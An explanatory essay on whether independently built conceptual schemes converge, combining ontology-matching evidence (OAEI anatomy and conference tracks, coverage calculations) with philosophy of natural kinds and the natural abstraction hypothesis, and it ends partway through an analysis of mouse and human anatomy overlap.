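# Do independently built conceptual schemes converge, and what does that mean for concepts shared by AI and people?

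## What are conceptual schemes, and what would count as convergence?

A conceptual scheme is the set of concepts, and the relations among them, that someone uses to divide up a subject. Anatomists divide the body into organs and tissues, conference organisers divide their guests into authors, reviewers and speakers, and every language has words for kin, colours and animals. Separately built schemes converge to the extent that they make the same divisions. Philosophers have long asked whether this happens. Engineers have had a practical reason to ask since the 1990s, because computers can pool records from two hospitals or laboratories only if somebody works out which categories in the two sets correspond. Their work and cross-cultural research have both produced measurable evidence, which now bears on whether separately trained artificial intelligence (AI) models divide the world in the same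 way as each other and as people.

### Concepts, schemes and ontologies

In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. The information a person associates with a concept is separate from the concept itself. A layperson who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, but still shares the doctor's concept of arthritis. Different concepts can also refer to the same object. Babylonian astronomers had one concept of a morning star and another of an evening star, both of which referred to Venus. Sharing a concept is therefore different from sharing beliefs or referring to the same object.

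Philosophers dispute the idea of a conceptual scheme. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) tied schemes to languages, so that speakers of two languages share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other. He argued that a total failure of translation is unintelligible, because we can make sense of different points of view only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them. Partial failures remain possible, and empirical work can study them. His argument implies that any two schemes we can compare already have a good deal in common, so we will never find complete divergence by comparing schemes. He also warned that keeping the same words does not show that people have kept the same concepts.

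In computer science, an ontology is a conceptual scheme written down formally so that a computer can reason over it. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, describes it as a vocabulary plus a set of explicit assumptions about what the words mean. Each category in the vocabulary is a class, such as "reviewer". Each assumption is an axiom, a logical statement taken as always true, such as "every reviewer is a person". The simplest ontologies contain only a hierarchy of classes and subclasses, while richer ones add axioms about other relations. In 1992, Tom Gruber defined an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization". Later writers added that the conceptualisation must be shared, a condition that *What is an Ontology?* (2018) finds dubious. This condition would also be awkward for any study of convergence, because it would build some agreement into the definition.

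### Two ontologies of one conference

Suppose that two organisers, Ana and Ben, have never met, and that each writes a six-class ontology of an academic conference. Ana looks after submissions. Her classes are Person, Author, Reviewer, Paper, Accepted Paper and Talk, and her axioms make Author and Reviewer subclasses of Person, and Accepted Paper a subclass of Paper. Ben looks after the programme. His classes are Human, Speaker, Referee, Paper, Short Paper and Presentation; Speaker and Referee come under Human, and Short Paper comes under Paper. By "Paper" Ana means any manuscript that someone submits. Ben means only a manuscript that the conference has accepted and will print. The main correspondences between their classes are these:

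| Ana's class | Relation | Ben's class |
|---|---|---|
| Person | equivalent to | Human |
| Reviewer | equivalent to | Referee |
| Accepted Paper | equivalent to | Paper |
| Talk | equivalent to | Presentation |
| Paper | broader than | Paper |
| Accepted Paper | broader than | Short Paper |
| Author | overlaps with | Speaker |

"Broader" becomes "narrower" when read from right to left, so Ben's Short Paper is narrower than Ana's Accepted Paper. Author and Speaker only overlap, since some authors don't attend and an invited speaker may not have submitted a paper. If every author gives a talk one year and nobody else does, the two classes have the same members that year. They are still different classes, because their members could differ the next year. Guarino builds this into the formal account by making a concept depend on what would fall under it in every possible state of affairs. Guarino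 concedes that this test is still a little coarse, because it cannot distinguish "triangle" from "trilateral".

Each row of the table is a correspondence, to which engineers usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1. In a medical example from *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (2025), "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue" in the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, is equivalent to "clear cell sarcoma" in the Disease Ontology. A set of correspondences between two ontologies is an alignment. The word means something quite different in "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A merger joins the two ontologies into one. According to Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, a glossary from Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko's 2007 textbook, whatever follows from either original should also follow from the merged ontology. Ana and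 Ben have twelve classes between them and four equivalences, so their merger would have eight classes.

Programs called matchers propose alignments automatically, and researchers score them against a reference alignment, the one that human curators have accepted as correct. Let the four equivalences in the table be the reference alignment. Leaving out the broader and narrower pairs follows common practice: as *AgentMap* (2026) notes, existing benchmarks supply equivalences and subclass links as separate tests. Now suppose that a matcher with a dictionary of synonyms proposes three equivalences: Person with Human, Reviewer with Referee, and Ana's Paper with Ben's Paper. Two of the three are right. If A is the set of proposed correspondences and R the reference set, the standard formulas, which *OAEI-LLM-T* (2025) sets out, give:

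- precision = |A ∩ R| / |A| = 2/3, or about 0.67
- recall = |A ∩ R| / |R| = 2/4, or 0.50
- F-measure = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 4/7, or about 0.57

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. A matcher that proposed all 36 possible pairs would have perfect recall but a precision of 4/36, giving an F-measure of 0.20.

The matcher's one error is a false friend, a pair of concepts with the same name but different meanings. Merging the ontologies using both that match and the correct one between Accepted Paper and Ben's Paper would commit Ana to the view that the conference accepts every submission. Real matchers make the same mistake. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) ran LogMap, an established matcher, on two ontologies of very general categories for defence data. LogMap equated their two "event" classes, although an event can last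 for hours in one ontology and is an instantaneous boundary in the other.

These scores compare a program's output with an answer key, so they don't measure convergence. A perfect matcher would score 1.0 even on two large ontologies that had only one class in common. Coverage comes closer to measuring convergence. It is the share of one scheme's classes that have an equivalent in the other, which for Ana and Ben is 4/6, or 0.67, in both directions. The two directions can differ. If Ben added six classes for catering and hotel rooms, coverage of Ana's classes would stay at 4/6 and coverage of his would fall to 4/12, even though they had no new disagreements. Low coverage may therefore mean only that one author included more topics.

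### Four grades of convergence

Coverage counts matching classes and ignores how they fit together, so it helps to distinguish four grades of agreement. At the lowest grade, each class in the coarser scheme can be formed by combining classes from the finer one. Ana and Ben fail this test over Author, because no combination of Ben's classes picks out exactly the people who submitted manuscripts. They could pass on printed papers if Ben had Short Paper and Long Paper classes and Ana had only Accepted Paper, because Ben's two classes together would cover the same papers as Ana's one. The test is lenient, since a scheme with one class for everything would pass it against any other scheme.

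Short and long papers also show how two schemes can agree in grouping but not in fineness, the next grade. Schemes agree in fineness when every class in each has an equivalent in the other, so that coverage is 1 in both directions. Ontologies of real conferences fall well short of this. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) runs a yearly contest for matchers. Its *Conference track* (2025) uses sixteen English-language ontologies of conference organisation, with between 14 and 140 classes each. Even if every class in the smallest had an equivalent in the largest, coverage of the largest would be 10%.

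The third grade concerns relations. If Ben has exactly Ana's six classes, under any names, coverage is perfect. But Ana may still link each Talk to the Accepted Paper it presents, while Ben links each Talk only to its speaker. A computer could then work out which papers the audience heard on Tuesday from Ana's records, but not from Ben's. Hierarchies can differ too. In *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative*, Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues (2017) compare an ontology of mouse anatomy with one of human anatomy. The two are similar in size and share many labels, but about a third of the mouse classes sit directly under the topmost class, and the human hierarchy is on average twice as deep.

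The final test is whether the schemes can be joined without contradiction. Suppose Ben adopts Ana's classes, hierarchy and links between classes, so that the pair passes the test of relations. Ana's axioms require at least three reviewers for every accepted paper, and Ben's allow at most two. Each ontology is sound on its own, but no accepted paper could exist in the merged one. Engineers call such a merger incoherent, because its axioms force a class to be empty. Alignments made by experts can have the same defect. According to Dragisic and colleagues, before 2010 the mouse and human anatomy ontologies were incoherent when merged using their own reference alignment.

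But passing this last test can mean very little. Ana's and Ben's original ontologies, which failed on grouping, would join without contradiction because neither contains an axiom that could clash with the other's. Guarino makes the related point that the formal models of two ontologies may overlap even where their intended meanings do not. A coherent merger is good evidence of agreement only if both sides wrote enough axioms to make a conflict possible. A conflict also doesn't always lie in the concepts, since Ana and Ben may mean the same thing by "accepted paper" and work under different house rules.

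### How independent are two schemes?

Agreement at any of these grades is evidence about the world only if the schemes had a real chance to differ. Suppose, for illustration, that an anatomist marks a boundary between two tissues with probability 0.9 if there is a natural division at that spot, and with probability 0.3 if there is none. One anatomist's mark then favours a natural division by a factor of 3. Marks by two independent anatomists favour it by 0.81 to 0.09, a factor of 9. But if the second anatomist copied the first, the factor is still 3, however many more anatomists copy the mark. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the 1880s Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in some 350 cultures, and Francis Galton objected that the cultures might have borrowed their customs or inherited them from common ancestors.

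Two conceptual schemes can share a source even if neither was copied from the other. One such source is a common language, which already draws some boundaries between concepts. English has the words "author" and "reviewer", so two English speakers who use them to describe a conference may be reflecting English vocabulary more than the conference itself. Related languages have a weaker effect of the same kind. *From Text to Thought* points out that studies often count Italy and Spain as independent cases although 80% of their lexicons overlap. Shared textbooks also pass on boundaries, including arbitrary ones, and their influence is harder to detect. Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Alignment* lists influences that may not appear in the ontology itself: its authors' experience, the general-purpose ontologies and design patterns they prefer, and the data they start from. Two ontologies may look independent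 because nobody recorded what their authors had read.

A shared purpose can produce agreement even between people who have no contact. Everyone who runs a peer-reviewed conference has to keep track of who reviews what, and so needs a class for reviewers. Such agreement is evidence about the world, but only about which distinctions serve that job, and people with another job may need others. *Bridging mouse and human anatomies*, for example, contrasts the mouse ontology with the Foundational Model of Anatomy, a human anatomy with classes for boundaries, landmarks and voids that matter in surgery and clinical imaging. The paper attributes the two ontologies' radically different modelling decisions to their different purposes.

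Work on nations shows how much copying and inheritance can distort a comparison. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reanalysed twelve published correlations between national characteristics. Once they allowed for geographic and linguistic closeness, half of the twelve were compatible with no association. In one of their examples, Tonga and Tuvalu have similar customs because both inherited them from a common Polynesian population, so treating them as separate cases counts one case twice.

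If two schemes began independently but were later harmonised, comparing their current versions partly measures the work of the people who reconciled them. For example, curators had harmonised and extended the mouse and human anatomies that Dragisic and colleagues describe before the pair became a benchmark. Some schemes are designed to agree from the start. *Simplified ontologies allowing comparison of developmental mammalian gene expression* presents ontologies that began with a research consortium's request for a simple mouse ontology to align with existing human ones.

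A common origin need not always make conceptual schemes more alike. All sixteen conference ontologies come from one collection, SWOE's *OntoFarm Project*, which drew on different conferences and conference software to simulate the variety of ontologies in practice. Some of their variety may therefore reflect the project's aim. Ordinarily, though, disagreement between related schemes is more informative than agreement. If two people with the same language, training and purpose still classify things differently, then neither the subject nor their training required a single classification.

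### Comparing learned representations

A trained AI model represents each input, such as a word or a picture, as a long list of numbers rather than through a written list of classes and axioms. Training adjusts the model until these numbers are useful for its task. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers call this arrangement of points an embedding. As *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) explains, a system that learns from text will place "cat" near "dog" because the two words occur in similar contexts. The individual numbers have no meaning outside the model. A second model may have more or fewer coordinates, and its seventh coordinate has no particular connection to the seventh coordinate of the first.

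Two models with different coordinates can still have the same pattern of distances between items. To check, a researcher gives both models the same items, computes for each model a table of how similar every item is to every other, and correlates the two tables. If both models place "cat" near "dog" and far from "violin", the tables will resemble each other. The correlation measures how closely the models agree in grouping and relating items, but it can't test whether they contradict each other, because the tables contain no axioms. Roads and Love asked whether such tables could be used to match the items in one system to those in another without shared labels. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings, and only one is correct. Working with embeddings of text and images, they sampled pairings of varying accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones made the tables match better.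 With 10 concepts the link was weak, a rank correlation of 0.16; with 30 it was 0.67, and with 100 it was 0.96, because a concept's position among many others is much more distinctive than its position among a few. However, most of their analysis used embeddings from data that people had annotated, so human categories had already helped shape the systems being compared.

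## Why might independent schemes converge, and why might they not?

Roads and Love could match concepts across two systems without labels because both systems arranged the concepts similarly. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether, and why, separately built schemes should resemble each other. Some think the world has divisions that anyone who wants to predict or explain things will eventually find. Sceptics answer that the same evidence fits many schemes, or that different purposes call for different schemes. A more recent proposal attributes agreement to the conditions under which people or machines learn, so the agreement may disappear when those conditions change.

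### Kinds that causes hold together

A natural kind is a category, such as copper or oxygen, that reflects a real division in nature and not just a human convention. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". On that view, two peoples who had never met would have little reason to sort the same materials the same way.

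Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains why arbitrary categories would undermine learning from experience. Suppose that every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next piece to conduct only if we have reason to think it shares that structure. A category with arbitrary boundaries gives us no such reason. Yet chemists generalise about substances successfully, so their categories can't be arbitrary. Locke saw this difficulty, and in places suggested that people who study nature should define substances by the properties they observe to go together.

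Boyd claims that people have to discover the definition of any kind that matters for prediction or explanation by investigation, and cannot settle it by convention. His reason is that such a kind will support reliable predictions only if the causal structure of the world determines which properties define it. He also claims that a word refers to such a kind because of causal links between the kind's members and the way people use the word, even if nobody in the community knows the correct definition. Two groups can therefore refer to the same kind while defining it differently, so comparing their written definitions may understate how far they agree.

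Many kinds have no neat list of properties that every member shares. In Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, a kind can instead consist of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs usually have four legs, fur and a keen sense of smell because they inherit these from other dogs and develop in similar ways, but a three-legged dog is still a dog. Independent observers should therefore agree about typical dogs but may differ over animals at the edge of the cluster, such as dog-wolf crosses.

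Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, called Boyd's property-cluster account the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds, but would not extend it to kinds of people. In the paper that prompted Boyd's, Hacking argued that people see themselves and behave differently in response to how others categorize them, which changes what the category describes. Boyd thinks that social categories can still be natural kinds if explanations depend on them. If Hacking is right, societies should agree less on how to classify people than on how to classify metals or organs, because each society's categories partly shape the people it classifies. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, adds that some natural kinds are not property clusters and some clusters are not natural kinds. If so, finding a stable cluster does not show that every scheme ought to have a class for it.

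### Summaries that matter far away

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, starts his argument for convergence from prediction. In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things could affect its speed, from the weather to the phase of the moon, but in practice a dozen or so variables are enough to predict it. A more precise example is a box of bouncing balls that lose no energy. Collisions soon scramble all information about where each ball started, and only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box still help to predict what happens later.

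One argument for convergence is that different minds should settle on the same summaries because most details never affect anything at a distance. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The position of each of the cat's hairs has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's own position and direction matter a great deal to the mouse, as they would to almost any other animal nearby, whatever it wanted.

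The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

- The information about a system that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- A wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a simulation of a randomly wired network in which two distant regions had 110 variables each, but only 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts, were needed to capture the relationship between them. That supports the first claim, but the simulation could not test the third, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of random networks.

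The hypothesis allows some minds to lack concepts that others have. Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric people on a tropical island, who would have no concept of snow. But he denies that two peoples who both know snow will have slightly different concepts of it. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this claim with a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and its temperature. Another could in principle track only some weighted sum of the two, and slightly varying the weights would produce an endless series of near-identical concepts. Wentworth instead expects minds to use a roughly discrete set of concepts, with gaps between them. He argues that people could not otherwise learn what a word means from a few examples.

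That makes the hypothesis easier to test. Many pairs of classes with nearly but not quite the same meaning would count against it. Low coverage between two ontologies would not, since the people who built them may have needed different concepts.

### Natural latents and the translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity in somebody's model of the world that they do not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that an observer can see, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

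- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To somebody who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

If X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, and 700 flips in the first batch land heads, an observer who doesn't know the bias should expect roughly 700 heads in the second. An observer who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because each batch gives an imprecise estimate of the bias. The standard error of an estimate from 1,000 flips is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 0.014, so the estimate might be 0.69 from one batch and 0.71 from the other.

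Other quantities fail one condition or the other. The result of the 417th flip fails redundancy, because we can't determine it from the second batch. Whether the coin favours heads or tails fails mediation, because if we know only that it favours heads, seeing 700 heads in the first batch still gives us reason to expect about 700 in the second, rather than 550 or 950.

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that anything recoverable from each observation separately must also be recoverable from any variable that mediates between them. In the coin example, the two batches have nothing in common except the bias, so any information that both contain must also be in the bias. They check this using the majority result in a batch, heads or tails, treating all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. After seeing one batch, the average uncertainty about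 the majority in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

Their main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models contain different latent variables. It rests on these assumptions:

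- Both agents reason with probabilities, in the manner of Bayesian statistics, and both divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things.
- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so that it accounts for the whole of the connection between X₁ and X₂.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the first theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his latent. He could use X₁ because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice can be sure of translating from both only if she can work out her latent from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.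 If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's latent still approximately determines Alice's.

A function of Bob's latent may be coarser than the latent. For example, if Bob records the bias and every flip in the first batch, Alice can get the bias from his records, but he can't recover the flips from hers. The guarantee therefore ensures only agreement in grouping, the lowest of the four grades of convergence. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they also agree in fineness.

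In many situations no natural latent exists. An exact one requires some quantity that X₁ and X₂ each determine, and that accounts for the whole connection between them. For example, the heights of a mother and daughter are correlated, but we can't work out the genes they share from either height alone. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't show that anybody will use it. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that minds will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, which should suit a mind with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines on its own, which should suit a mind that cannot rely on any one input. They also cite evidence from AI, including the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality.

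### The same evidence, different concepts

Two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to this problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Quine developed a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could translate it to fit whichever meaning they preferred.

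Quine concluded that people could write rival translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers say and do, with no further fact to make one of them correct. If he was right, using words in the same way can never establish that people share concepts. The two "event" classes that LogMap wrongly equated look like a practical case. People could apply both to the same occasion, although an event in one class lasts for hours and an event in the other is an instantaneous boundary. The axioms exposed the difference there, but Quine would reply that axioms also contain words, which somebody has to interpret. Ontologists can usually ignore this problem because they learned the words in the same language. That shared language is also one of the reasons their agreement is hard to interpret.

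Children's learning is evidence that people narrow down the possibilities in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that the babies must have picked out nearly all the likely meanings before hearing the words. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine suggested that natural selection has given people an inborn sense of which things are similar. This would explain much of the agreement among people, but because the explanation relies on common ancestry, it gives no reason to expect the same concepts in a mind with a different origin.

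Nelson Goodman showed that evidence also fails to settle which concepts to use in prediction. His example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen date, say the first day of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later would be green, while the second implies that they would be blue.

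"Grue" applies to things that are examined before 2100 and are green, and to all other things that are blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Goodman showed that we can object to the date in the definition of "grue" only if we start with "green" and "blue". A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". Goodman favoured "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, which makes "green" better entrenched. If entrenchment is all that favours a concept, communities with separate histories could entrench different ones. Boyd would say instead that "green" does better because it fits the world's causes and "grue" does not.

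The translation theorem doesn't settle this dispute. Suppose Alice uses "green" and Bob uses "grue". They make the same predictions about emeralds examined before 2100, and each can translate the other's word perfectly. But they make different predictions about later emeralds, so the second assumption fails and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. A long run of agreement supports a translation only for the kinds of cases it included.

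### One world, many purposes

John Dupré accepts that categories can be real but denies that any single set of them is the correct one. He developed this position, promiscuous realism, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). Botanists, for example, reserve the name "cedar" for one genus, which supports predictions about a tree's cones and ancestry. Timber merchants also use the name for western red cedar, a member of the cypress family, because its wood is aromatic and resists rot. Their category helps predict how long a fence will last. Neither group is mistaken, and neither would gain by adopting the other's category.

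Boyd's position is closer to Dupré's than it first appears, since he requires a classification to suit our projects as well as fit nature. If both are right, two botanists should agree with each other much more than either agrees with a merchant. In a thesis comparing an account like Boyd's with two versions of promiscuous realism, Ball (2016) finds all three inconsistent. He recommends accepting that our knowledge of kinds is ambiguous while still holding that kinds are real.

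Sometimes people with the same purpose need different concepts because they have different tools. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of traditional navigators in the Pacific. To sail between two islands, they imagine a third and track how its position changes against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, used to navigating by chart, assumed the third island was an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. The traditional navigators had just as much trouble understanding the charts.

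Wentworth replies that needs affect which natural abstractions people use, but not what the abstractions are. Another commenter on the same post says this might fail when a perfect summary of a system, one that loses nothing relevant, is too large for a mind to hold. A perfect summary doesn't depend on anybody's goals, but a mind that can't hold it has to leave something out, and the best choice of what to leave out depends on what that mind wants. This suggests that purposes should matter little for gases and gears, where a few numbers are enough, and more for ecosystems, diseases and societies, where people can't keep track of everything relevant.

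### How different can two schemes be?

Davidson's argument against wholly alien schemes limits how far schemes can disagree. He reasoned that we can recognise sounds or marks as a language only if we can begin to interpret them, and that to interpret them we must assume the speakers are mostly right, by our own standards, about what is in front of them. If we supposed that the linguist's speakers were wrong about nearly everything, we would have no basis for taking "gavagai" to be about rabbits or anything else. So evidence that a people's scheme was entirely untranslatable would be equally good evidence that they were not speaking a language.

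The argument does not rule out local differences, and it helps to explain how people find them. Ana and Ben already agree about people, reviewers and talks, so they can discover that "Paper" means different things to them.

Davidson was more cautious about how to describe such a difference. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which is another kind. Your friend may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. Either explanation fits the remark, and Davidson thought there could be no general rule for deciding whether to change our account of a speaker's beliefs or of their concepts. Asking the friend to define "yawl" or to look at the boat again often makes one explanation much more plausible. But someone comparing two finished ontologies can't ask such questions, so they may take a mistake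 for a difference in concepts, or the reverse.

### Convergence under shared pressures

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, takes a middle position in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Kulveit expects separate learners to arrive at similar concepts if they face similar pressures and learn in similar surroundings, but their concepts may stop agreeing when either changes.

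Some pressures toward convergence act on every physical mind. Each has limited memory and energy, so it gains from compressing what it knows. An exact physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but if we treat the apple as a single object, a handful, such as its position and momentum, is often enough. Pressures from a mind's surroundings vary more. Kulveit expects aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects, because the same physics applies to them. Aliens that were also about our size and lived as we do should have concepts like liquid, container and tool. Only those that studied the Earth or learned from human data would be likely to share our concepts of chairs, money and promises.

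Image classifiers are Kulveit's main example of fragile agreement. They label ordinary photographs much as people do, but go wrong on adversarial images, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead them. Their errors became much more like human errors when researchers trained them to give consistent answers about the same picture at several resolutions. So the human-like concepts depended on the learner as well as on the photographs.

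Kulveit accepts the mathematics of natural latents and regards them as one important source of convergence among several. The dispute is over what we can infer from agreement between learners. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, a programme of research on natural abstractions, includes a "mind-first" line of work, which examines neural networks to learn about abstractions in the world. If Kulveit is right, a concept that appears in every network may reflect only what the networks have in common.

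A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, since any learner has to predict well and save time and memory. If these two pressures are enough to determine a learner's concepts, there is little practical difference between a concept that belongs to the world and one that all learners share. The commenter also expects creatures with different senses to share many concepts. The adversarial images weigh against the strongest form of this objection, because the classifiers were under pressure to predict but still learned something different from what people learn. The images don't refute it, since a classifier only has to get labels right, and a learner with broader tasks might have less room to differ from people.

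In a separate comment thread, participants return to Goodman's problem. If concepts are clusters of similar things, which things cluster depends on how we measure similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their red, green and blue content may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One participant infers that natural abstractions would need a uniquely correct way of measuring similarity, which nobody has established. Another replies that the theory relies on probabilities, not distances. If we smoothly distort a plot of points from two sources, the visible clusters may vanish, but we can still work out that there were two sources and make a good guess at which produced each point. This answers the worry about measuring similarity but does not help with "grue", where the two sides disagree about the probabilities themselves.

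Kulveit is most concerned about whether moral concepts converge, and does not know whether an AI model that has learned a concept of good from human data has a natural abstraction or one that agrees with ours only under familiar conditions. The commenter who defends universal pressures guesses that the human concept of good is not natural. Another suggests that human cultures share the concept because all humans are social primates, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it. The same uncertainty affects ontology identification, the problem of finding the part of an AI model that corresponds to a given human concept, because the model may have no exact counterpart.

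### Where agreement should be strong and weak

| Account | Agreement should be strong | Agreement should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd: natural kinds | Where stable mechanisms keep properties together, as in chemistry and anatomy | At the edges of clusters, and for categories that explain nothing |
| Wentworth: natural abstractions | On the meaning of any concept that both sides use, if it summarises what matters far away | On which concepts each side uses |
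| Quine: indeterminacy | On when to apply a word | On what the word refers to, with no evidence that could settle it |
| Goodman: entrenchment | Among people with a common history of using the same words | Between separate histories, and in new kinds of case |
| Dupré: promiscuous realism | Among people with the same purpose | Between purposes, even for the same objects |
| Kulveit: convergent abstractions | Among similar learners with similar data and pressures | When the learner, the data or the pressures change |

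Every account in the table is compatible with two anatomists both having a class for the heart, so we can't use that kind of agreement to choose between the accounts.

Comparisons that change one condition at a time are more useful. If people from unconnected traditions classify the same animals for different purposes and still agree, the evidence favours Boyd over Dupré. If their classifications differ by purpose but match wherever people share a purpose, the evidence favours Dupré. Kulveit's hypothesis is harder to test on people, who all have much the same brains, senses and size, but AI models can supply some of the missing variation.

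The type of mismatch also helps distinguish these views. Wentworth can accept a great many classes with no counterpart, and classes broader or narrower than their counterparts. He would find it much harder to explain frequent near misses, in which two experts on the same subject mean almost but not exactly the same thing. Dupré would expect near misses mainly between people with different jobs. Quine's thesis doesn't imply how often near misses should occur, because it concerns differences that would remain after people had agreed on every observable use of a word.

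## How much do independently written ontologies overlap?

On Boyd's account, conceptual schemes should agree most where stable mechanisms keep properties together, as they do in a mammal's body. In the best-studied pair of ontologies, one describes mouse anatomy and the other human anatomy. At most 55% of the mouse classes and 46% of the human classes have an equivalent in the other ontology. Vocabularies of archaeology and cultural history overlap much less.

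The data come from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a yearly contest for programs that match equivalent classes across ontologies. Its headline results are F-measures, which score how well the programs find these matches. Coverage, the share of classes that have an equivalent in the other ontology, is a better guide to convergence. In 2025 the best program for matching mouse and human anatomy had an F-measure of 0.94, although about half of the classes had no equivalent.

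### How a campaign works

Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, trace the initiative to two events in 2004. A single campaign followed in 2005, and the organisers have presented the results at a workshop on ontology matching every year since 2006. The 2025 campaign had 20 matchers and 12 tracks, each a set of matching tasks on one subject. A typical task consists of two ontologies and a reference alignment.

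The organisers released the 2025 test cases at the end of June and accepted comments and error reports for a month before freezing them. Developers then had until the end of September to run and adjust their matchers. In the last phase, the organisers ran the matchers themselves where they could and compared the output with the reference alignments.

Developers can see many of the reference alignments while they work. The anatomy reference, for example, was secret until 2010 and has been public since 2011, according to Dragisic and colleagues. Some of the high scores on old tasks may therefore reflect years of tuning to known answers. Tuning has no effect on coverage, which doesn't depend on any matcher. OAEI (2026) lists the same two anatomies and the biomedical track for the 2026 campaign, but no separate conference track. The scores below are from 2025.

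### Mouse and human anatomy

The mouse ontology has 2,744 classes and belongs to a database of gene expression in mice. The human one has 3,304 classes and is a section of the NCI Thesaurus, the cancer vocabulary. As a baseline, the organisers use a very simple matcher that equates two classes only if their names are identical after minor tidying. In 2025 it proposed 946 pairs, with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622. These three numbers are enough to work out the size of the reference alignment and the coverage:

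- correct pairs that the baseline found: 946 × 0.997 ≈ 943
- pairs in the reference alignment: 943 / 0.622 ≈ 1,516
- coverage of the mouse ontology: 1,516 / 2,744 ≈ 55%
- coverage of the human ontology: 1,516 / 3,304 ≈ 46%

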